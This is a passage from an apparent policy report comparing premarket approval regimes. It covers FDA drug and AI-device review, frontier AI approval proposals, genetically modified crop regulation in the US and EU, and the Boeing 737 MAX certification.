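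The example of 2,000 drugs shows why a threshold as loose as 25 percent could make sense. With a single trial of the same size, about 250 useless drugs would pass, 225 more than under the stricter threshold, but so would about 983 useful ones, 183 more. The looser threshold does less harm overall if keeping out a useful drug is at least 1.23 times as bad as letting in a useless one (225 / 183), which is probably true for a patient who will otherwise die within a year.

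That calculation assumes that half of all candidate drugs work. If only one in ten did, the looser threshold would let through 405 more useless drugs and only 37 more useful ones, and a false refusal would have to be about 11 times as bad as a false approval to justify the change. The results also leave out effects after approval. Doctors might find it harder to choose between many weakly tested drugs, and patients might refuse to join later trials once they could get the drug by prescription.

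### User fees and deadlines

Until the 1990s the FDA depended on Congress for the money to review drugs, and companies complained of long delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 allowed the agency to charge companies for reviews and spend the money on more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to complete most reviews by set dates. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for well over half of the FDA's work on human drugs.

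The extra staff made reviews faster. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to GAO's 2002 report on the programme. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

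The deadlines seem to have changed how reviewers behaved, though they did not change the legal default. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA decisions bunched in the weeks before the new deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at any other time, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later severe safety warning.

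Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data. Difficult drugs might be more common close to the deadline because reviewers take longer over them, but they should also be common among drugs approved after their deadlines, which the comparison group included. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a deadline can lead to false approvals even when the law gives the regulator as long as it needs.

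Critics also worry that fees give companies influence over their regulator. The programme needs renewal every five years, and the FDA negotiates new performance targets with industry each time. For the programme's first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already in use. GAO found that the agency had also moved money away from its other work, because the law let it collect the fees only if it maintained its own spending on drug reviews.

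### The 510(k) route for devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Many devices in Class I, the lowest, need no review before sale. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the company to supply evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most devices that fall between these extremes and need a review go through a process called 510(k), named after a section of the law.

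Under 510(k), the company chooses an older device that is legally on the market, known as the predicate, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology is different, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

| | New drug, 1938 law | New drug, 1962 law | Device under 510(k) |
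|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and works as claimed | The device is substantially equivalent to an older one |
| If the FDA does nothing | Sale goes ahead | No sale | No sale |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | Refusal, after the offer of a hearing | Refusal, after the offer of a hearing | No clearance |

The easier 510(k) standard takes much less of the FDA's time. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court cited averages of 1,200 hours for a premarket approval and 20 hours for a 510(k) review. The FDA could not give every device the longer review without many more staff.

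If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route. The FDA then reviews the device on its own merits and creates a new category, with rules that later devices of the same kind must meet. Those devices can go through 510(k) with the original as their predicate.

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed all 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. The agency authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Of the 1,614 entries, 1,553 (96.2 percent) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. About three-quarters were for radiology. Some entries are new versions of the same product, so Alshahrani estimates that the list covers about 1,195 distinct devices.

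One De Novo decision can support many later products. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that examines brain scans and alerts the stroke team if it detects a possible blocked artery. By mid-2026, 27 groups of manufacturers had received 85 later 510(k) clearances in the same category.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next when each is cleared by comparison with an earlier one, its predicate. Suppose reviewers accept any new stroke software that misses at most one more stroke in 100 than its predicate. After ten generations, the newest product could miss ten more strokes in 100 than the original, even though each product passed its comparison. The FDA can prevent this if the rules it sets with a De Novo decision include a minimum accuracy for every later device.

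### Testing and recalls of AI devices

Many AI devices have reached the market without a study on new patients. Companies usually run the software on stored scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the public documents for 717 devices. Only 33 (5 percent) had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study first and then collect the data. Only 56 (8 percent) had been tested with a human user, even though a radiologist may trust the software too much or ignore its warnings.

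Recalls give some idea of what this testing misses. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some several times. Of the 182 recall events, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty, they estimated that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation.

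A later study suggests a weaker link between the lack of a clinical study and recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, of which companies recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent for devices with one. But whether or not they had a clinical study, devices that combined software with hardware had a much higher recall rate (12.1 percent) than software alone (2.1 percent). After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7 percent chance with one. The ranges around both estimates were wide and overlapped heavily.

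Recalls are also a poor measure of false approvals. A careful company may recall a device that a careless one would leave on sale. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls, which could reflect worse products or closer scrutiny. Software can also become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or see different patients. *AEGIS* points out that this gradual decline is not a reportable event, so it never appears in the FDA's adverse event database.

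### Changes agreed in advance

A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but developers can retrain AI software every few months. If each update needed a new review, companies might leave old versions in use even when they had better ones. The FDA therefore lets a company describe its intended changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission.

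In its final guidance of August 2025, the FDA asks for three documents: a list of the planned changes, a description of how the company will develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*). A plan does not allow the software to keep learning without supervision, nor does it cover new medical uses or let the company freely replace one model with another.

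Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from scans, shows how such a plan works. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that an updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The developers kept the patient data used for training separate from the data used for the final test. They also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

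These plans combine premarket approval with self-assessment. The regulator decides in advance which tests an update must pass, and the company runs the tests and judges the results. The approach suits changes a company can foresee, such as retraining the same software on more scans. It is harder to apply to a chatbot built on another company's model, which that company might replace at short notice.

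### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

Most AI devices on the FDA's list do one narrow task, such as measuring a heart or marking a possible tumour. Generative AI can respond to questions that nobody anticipated, and can give a different answer each time. By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

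In August 2026 FDA asked for comments on how it should review generative AI-enabled medical devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not set or propose any rules. FDA also left open whether its existing powers would cover the ideas in the paper.

The FDA's discussion paper grades risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting on its own. The other is how much harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that explains a test result in plain language would score low on both, and one that prescribes heart drugs without a doctor would score high. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA did not explain how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels relate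 to Classes I to III. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

Nobody can test the software on every possible question, so the FDA suggests assessing it somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. The software would first take an exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance across different settings. The company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running the software in a hospital without letting it affect treatment. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA paper's suggestion that reviewers might compare the software with an expert panel or with "a median clinician in practice".

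The standard of proof would depend on what the software is compared with. Software as good as the median doctor would mean better care for a patient who has no doctor, but worse care for a patient who has an excellent one. Its mistakes could also be more systematic than doctors' mistakes. If 1,000 doctors each overlook a different rare disease, a second opinion will often help, but 1,000 copies of the same software may all overlook the same disease.

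The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would lower the premarket standard of proof, and the case for it depends on detecting harm in time. The weaknesses of the present adverse-event system suggest that monitoring would have to improve first.

Most companies that make medical chatbots will build them on another developer's general-purpose model. Under the approach in the FDA's paper, the device maker would still bear the burden of proving that the finished product is safe and effective. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file for device makers to refer to, but this would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. A device maker could therefore be responsible for a model that it did not train, cannot fully inspect and may not be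 able to stop from changing. The FDA asked what contracts or technical controls might help.

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales but wanted them refined. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment.

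### Whether the drug model suits frontier AI

White House officials have talked of an FDA-like review for the most capable AI models, an idea researchers had already debated for several years. Carpenter and Ezell conclude, for four main reasons, that approval regulation would be a poor fit for frontier AI if it were simply copied.

An AI model is hard to define as a regulated product. A drug has a fixed formula, whereas developers can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions after release. The regulator would have to decide which of these changes create a new product. The 1962 law also requires the FDA to judge a drug under the conditions of use on its proposed label, and a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. The FDA avoids this difficulty with medical chatbots by reviewing the finished device for a stated purpose, but that review would not show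 whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

Nobody knows the probability of the worst harms from AI, or even has a full list of them. Drug researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects, but they know to look for deaths, organ damage and other illness, and can compare patients who took the drug with those who did not. No equivalent trial exists for measuring an AI model's effect on the risk of a large cyberattack.

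An AI model may also harm people who don't use it, whereas a drug mostly harms the patients who take it. A company can stop selling a drug, but anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it, and no recall will reach every copy. Wrongly approving a model is therefore more serious, but harm could also begin before the approval decision if someone steals the model during testing.

Finally, responsibility is spread across many organisations. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product. A regulator that reviewed only the original developer could miss dangers that others introduced later. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They argue that regulators should experiment and learn from other forms of AI regulation, and that better testing methods could overcome some of these difficulties.

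The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws more encouraging lessons from the FDA in *Safe before Sale* (2023). It compares foundation models, general-purpose models that companies build products on, with the FDA's highest-risk class of devices, because both are novel, complex and hard for outsiders to assess. It recommends requiring approval at several points in a model's development and use, with the burden of proof on developers. Regulators and outside experts would have access to the model throughout, which partly answers the objection that models keep changing.

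AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* emphasises effectiveness as well as safety. Before 1962 drug companies could sell medicines that did nothing, and AI companies can still sell most products without proving that they work. The argument for requiring such proof is strongest for products sold with a specific claim, such as software that screens job applicants or detects fraud, and weaker for frontier models, whose developers may make no single claim that a trial could test.

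The three analyses differ mainly over how good the tests must be before a government requires approval. The FDA's history gives some support for starting early. The 1938 law came 24 years before Congress required well-controlled trials, and the agency improved its methods as it reviewed thousands of drugs. But reviewers in 1938 could at least check whether a drug had poisoned animals or patients. An AI regulator that started before anyone had a comparably direct test of danger would have to refuse nearly every model or approve models on evidence it could not interpret.

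## Genetically modified crops in the United States and Europe

In the 1990s, American and European officials had to decide how to regulate the same genetically modified crops, often from the same companies. The United States let companies sell food from these crops unless regulators had reason to object. The European Union (EU) kept such food off the market until its developer had shown it was safe and a public authority had agreed.

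Genetically modified plants carry DNA that scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. The most common kinds survive a particular weedkiller or produce their own insecticide.

### The American presumption of safety

In 1992 the FDA, which regulates most American food, announced that it would judge food from new plants by the food's characteristics. Maryanski, Flamm and Kahl explain in *FDA's Policy on Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties* that the policy covers every new variety, whether breeders used traditional or molecular methods.

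American law normally requires approval for food additives, but not for substances that experts generally recognise as safe. According to Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy*, the FDA presumed that all genetically engineered foods belonged to this exempt group, so companies did not have to submit them for review. The policy led to the American doctrine of substantial equivalence, which treats a modified food like its conventional counterpart if the two are essentially the same. Medical device law uses the same phrase, but requires the FDA to accept the comparison before the product goes on sale.

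The FDA's *Guidance to Industry for Foods Derived from New Plant Varieties* (1992) includes decision charts to help developers make the comparison. A developer checks whether toxins in the new plant raise a safety concern and whether important nutrients are within the usual range. The developer also checks whether the added gene came from a food that commonly causes allergies, and whether any new protein would make up a large part of people's diets. Depending on the answers, the charts end in "No concerns", "Consult FDA" or "New variety not acceptable".

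The allergy check can work well when scientists know what to look for. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to make them more nutritious for animals. Researchers tested the new protein on blood samples from people with Brazil nut allergies and found that it was an allergen. The company abandoned the product. For a protein from a soil bacterium that nobody has knowingly eaten, there are no allergic patients to provide samples, so developers must rely on indirect evidence, such as how quickly the protein breaks down in digestion.

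Developers can also consult the FDA before they sell a new food, a process that FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* describes as voluntary. If the agency's scientists are satisfied with the developer's summary of its tests, they reply by letter that they have no further questions, but they do not certify that the food is safe. The developers of the main modified crops have sought these letters, which reassure grain buyers and food companies. In 2001 the FDA proposed to require 120 days' notice before sale, but it never completed the rule.

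The rest of the American system is less permissive. If a crop is engineered to make its own insecticide, EPA must approve the insecticide, and the Agriculture Department controls the planting of some engineered crops.

### Developers who judged their own exemption

In 2020 the Agriculture Department exempted several kinds of engineered plant from its controls. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* describes the central exemption, which covered plants with changes that conventional breeding could also achieve. A developer could decide that its plant qualified without telling the department. It could also request a letter of confirmation, which could help reassure customers.

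By December 2024, developers had obtained exemptions for at least 99 plants, according to ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024). The number of exempt plants could be higher, because a developer that judged its own plant exempt did not have to report it.

That month a federal court in California struck down the whole rule. National Law Review's *District Court Grants Summary Judgment in Part to Plaintiffs* reports that the court found the conventional-breeding exemptions arbitrary and faulted the department for leaving its powers over harmful weeds out of the rule. But the court rejected the claim that the department had unlawfully delegated its authority. It therefore objected to the department's reasons for the exemptions, and did not hold that developers may never judge their own compliance.

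Earlier exemption letters remained valid, and the department restarted its older procedures between January and March 2025, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. The older rules were not stricter for every plant, because they mainly covered plants made with genetic material from a plant pest, such as a bacterium that infects crops. Some gene-edited plants therefore fell outside them.

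### Europe's moratorium and the trade dispute

The EU has required approval for modified crops since the early 1990s. In October 1998 it stopped granting new approvals, although no law had suspended them. Five governments declared in 1999 that they would block applications until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients through the food chain. The European Commission could have continued the approval process without those governments' support but did not.

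The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's moratorium on approvals. The EU ended the moratorium in May 2004 by approving imports of a modified sweetcorn. In 2006, the WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in the approval process, and that the EU had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 individual applications at issue.

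The panel's ruling limited how long the EU could keep a crop off the market by failing to reach a decision, but the panel did not object to requiring approval or decide whether the crops were safe. It also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. The bans did not qualify as temporary restrictions based on incomplete evidence, because the EU's own scientists had found enough evidence to assess these crops.

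### How authorisation became deadlocked

The EU's present system is based on two laws. Directive 2001/18 governs the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment, and Regulation 1829/2003 governs their use in food and animal feed. Under the 2003 regulation, the developer submits its studies, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives a scientific opinion, normally within six months. EFSA can pause this period while it waits for more data. The Commission then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it.

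Accepting or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority, which is now at least 55 percent of the governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Governments have repeatedly failed to reach this majority either for or against, even after a second vote in an appeal committee, so the decision has fallen to the Commission. In 2015 the Commission reported that it had adopted every authorisation under the 2003 regulation without the support of a qualified majority.

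The Commission has generally approved imports after a favourable opinion from EFSA, and European farmers feed large amounts of modified soya to their animals. It has been much more reluctant to approve crops for planting. Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507, and EFSA found in 2005 that it was unlikely to cause harm. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed the maize the following year, but they did not have enough votes to reject it. Pioneer had met its burden of proof according to the EU's scientists, but the maize cannot be planted without the Commission's approval, which it has still not given.

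In 2015 the EU tried to ease the deadlock by letting countries opt out of growing a crop that it had approved. A government can ask to exclude its territory and needs to give a reason only if the company objects within 30 days. It can then still impose a ban on grounds such as land use or economic effects. Seventeen countries and parts of two others soon opted out of growing modified maize. *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of GMOs* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports that the court upheld the procedure in the case of an Italian farmer who had planted the maize anyway. Italy could ban planting without evidence of danger, partly because the company had not objected and people could still import and buy the product.

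### The new rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 directive applied to plants produced by such newer methods. Breeders therefore needed full authorisation even for changes that might have arisen naturally, and laboratories could not always tell edited changes from natural ones.

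In June 2026 the EU created an easier route for some of these plants. *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) puts a plant in category 1 if its changes are of a kind that could occur in nature or conventional breeding. A breeder may delete any amount of DNA at a chosen place, but may replace or insert no more than 20 letters there, unless the new sequence comes from plants that breeders could cross with the crop. The plant may have at most 20 changes per copy of its basic set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six copies, so its limit is three times that of a plant with two.

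A tomato with five small deletions could therefore qualify for category 1, unless the breeder intended the changes to make it tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide. Plants with either trait go into category 2. Category 2 plants still need full authorisation, although the amount of safety data depends on the plant, and countries can still opt out of growing them. Category 1 plants are exempt from the GMO rules, and countries cannot opt out of growing them.

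The breeder still bears the burden of proof, but for category 1 it has to show what has changed in the plant's DNA, not that the changes are safe. Before a plant can go on sale, EFSA has 30 working days to check the evidence and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision. The default is still to keep the plant off the market, even if they miss these deadlines. The American exemption of 2020 relied on a similar comparison with conventional breeding, but let developers make it without an outside check.

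| Regime | What the developer must establish | Who decides | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA food policy, 1992 | The food is safe | The developer, with optional consultation | Sale goes ahead |
| US planting exemption, 2020–2024 | The plant meets the exemption criteria | The developer, with optional confirmation | Planting goes ahead |
| EU authorisation | The crop or food is safe | The Commission, after EFSA's opinion and a vote | No release |
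| EU category 1 | The genetic changes are within set limits | National authorities or the Commission | No release |

The EU reform still regulates plants partly by the process used to create them, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes it as regulating the final plant instead. Two plants with identical DNA can still face different rules, because the gene-edited one needs a declaration before release, its seeds need a label, and organic farmers cannot use it. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that the reform offers no new route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

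Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026) calls the limit of 20 changes arbitrary and warns that more than 90 percent of these plants could avoid a mandatory environmental assessment. The group campaigns against deregulation, but its objection to the limit has some merit because the number of changes does not measure their effects. A single deletion could disable a gene that keeps a toxin at a low level. The EU responds that conventional breeding can produce the same changes and carries comparable risks. Food whose composition has changed significantly will need a separate safety assessment.

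The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*), but it does not apply until 17 July 2028 (GMP+ International, *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted*). Until then, gene-edited plants still need full authorisation. The European Commission also has to specify what information a breeder must supply to prove that a plant belongs in category 1.

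The reform remains contested. Council of the EU records show that six governments voted against it in April and three abstained. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the EU's courts published two challenges in September, one from Slovakia and one from a group that includes German organic plant breeders. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said the reform was only about business and that he was worried about its effects on health, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026).

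The consumer group SAFE (2026) supports Slovakia's argument that all these plants are GMOs under the 2018 judgment and must follow the same rules as other GMOs. That argument looks weak on its own, because the court was interpreting the 2001 directive, which lawmakers can change, and the new regulation still classifies the plants as genetically modified. The challengers would have a stronger case if they showed that the exemption breaches the EU's treaties, which require environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle.

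### Evidence of harm and the cost of refusal

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from existing modified crops were less safe than conventional ones. They also compared long-term health trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less of them. They found no pattern suggesting harm, although such a comparison could easily miss a small effect.

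The evidence of damage is clearer in farming. Heavy use of one weedkiller on crops that tolerate it has helped resistant weeds spread, and some insects have become resistant to the insecticides that modified plants produce. The EU excluded weedkiller tolerance from category 1 partly for this reason, although the same problem can arise with conventionally bred plants.

Keeping modified crops separate has also proved difficult. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink maize only for animal feed and industrial use, because it could not rule out that the maize would cause allergies. Two years later, campaigners found traces of it in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested blood from 28 people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the StarLink protein was responsible.

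The harm from refusing modified crops is harder to measure. Scientists engineered Golden Rice to provide vitamin A, a lack of which can cause blindness and death in children. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that delays to the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over the previous decade.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the rice was ready for farmers to grow. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as much as the ones farmers already used. The early rice also contained little beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and a much richer version appeared only in 2005. Regulation and opposition may well have caused deaths, but the figure of 1.4 million includes losses from years when the rice itself was unfinished.

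### Zambia's choice in 2002

In 2002, drought left more than two million Zambians short of food, and the United States offered maize that included modified varieties. Zambia had no biosafety law and little capacity to test the grain. American officials pointed out that Americans had eaten the same maize for years, but many Zambians ate maize at nearly every meal, so this did not establish that it was safe for them. Farmers might also plant some of the grain, and the government feared losing exports to Europe if the modified maize spread.

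The government sent a delegation of scientists and economists to South Africa, the United States and several European countries. The delegation concluded that the evidence on safety was inconclusive, and President Levy Mwanawasa refused the maize. The UN's World Food Programme then had to find other food for people who were already hungry. There is no reliable count of how many people suffered or died because of the refusal.

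Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted modified maize only if it was milled first. Milled maize can't be planted, so this condition protected local crops and exports and did much less harm than refusing the food. It did not reassure anyone who thought the maize was unsafe to eat.

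## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification delegated to the manufacturer

Airlines cannot fly a new type of airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. This is premarket approval, with the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the FAA's checking. Under this system, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 despite a dangerous flaw in its flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

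Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The House report's harsher judgements deserve some caution, but it quotes Boeing's internal documents at length, and its account of the main facts matches JATR's.

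### How the FAA delegates

A manufacturer must show that its aircraft meets detailed safety standards, and the FAA must find that it does. Federal law lets the FAA delegate its part of this work to qualified people outside the agency, which it has done for more than 50 years. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under the present system, which the FAA introduced between 2005 and 2009, about 1,500 Boeing employees approve tests and documents on its behalf as "authorized representatives". Boeing selects, pays and supervises them, so they have the same conflict of interest as a private auditor paid by the company it audits.

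The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers because it has too few engineers to check everything, and because the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft better. It was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. For the MAX, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft.

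### How MCAS worked and grew

The MAX is an updated version of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like the older models. The software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

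Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. The software acted only when it detected both strong g-forces and a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It could tilt the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled badly at low speed near a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to these conditions and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed. Boeing also dropped the g-force requirement, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without strong g-forces.

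The low-speed version therefore relied on the angle of attack alone. The MAX had two sensors to measure it, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

Under certification rules, a "hazardous" failure should happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated the unintended activation of MCAS as hazardous at worst, so MCAS could rely on a single sensor.

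Boeing's calculation for the hazardous case also assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only one-thousandth of the time. Under that assumption, an MCAS failure rate below one in 10,000 hours was enough to meet the limit of one in 10 million (1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000). JATR noted that this was not a standard way to show compliance.

The rating also depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would respond to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have tilted by about 1.1 degrees in that time. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". On a real flight, a faulty sensor would also set off other warnings, and JATR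 found that Boeing had not adequately considered how these might distract the crew.

In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same fault had occurred on the same aircraft, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. Pilots could therefore recover from the fault, but most flights do not have a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

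### What Boeing told the FAA

The House committee traced several occasions when the FAA could have learned about the danger:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS | Boeing has no record of sharing the result |
| June 2013 | Staff decide to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification work and training | A Boeing representative agrees, and apparently does not tell the FAA |
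| March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger MCAS | Hours later, the FAA lets Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | The representative does not tell the FAA |

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of older 737s to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on that contract alone.

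Some FAA staff may have been briefed on MCAS, but they would not have learned what they needed to know from the paperwork. JATR found that Boeing did not update its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

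Not all of this broke the rules. For example, Boeing did not have to share the 2012 test result. Even the chief project engineer who approved the stronger MCAS told the House committee that he had not known about that test, or that the software relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. But in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year.

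### Delegation, information or expertise

Delegation gave much of the checking to people whose employer wanted a quick approval. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also required them to try to resolve problems inside the company before involving the FAA's experts. Even so, Boeing's representatives spotted the main dangers. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. An FAA engineer with only the outdated documents might have noticed less.

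The missing information also affected the FAA's decisions about what to delegate. The FAA initially kept the review of MCAS's safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The agency could hardly judge whether this work was low-risk without knowing how powerful MCAS had become. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

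A better-staffed agency might have asked for the missing details. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 62 Boeing representatives. Only six of the engineers were senior, and some of the technical staff were new to the work. The FAA also had very few certification specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, who would have been well placed to question the four-second assumption. But expertise is of limited use if managers ignore it, and the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other Boeing safety issues, including lightning protection on the 787.

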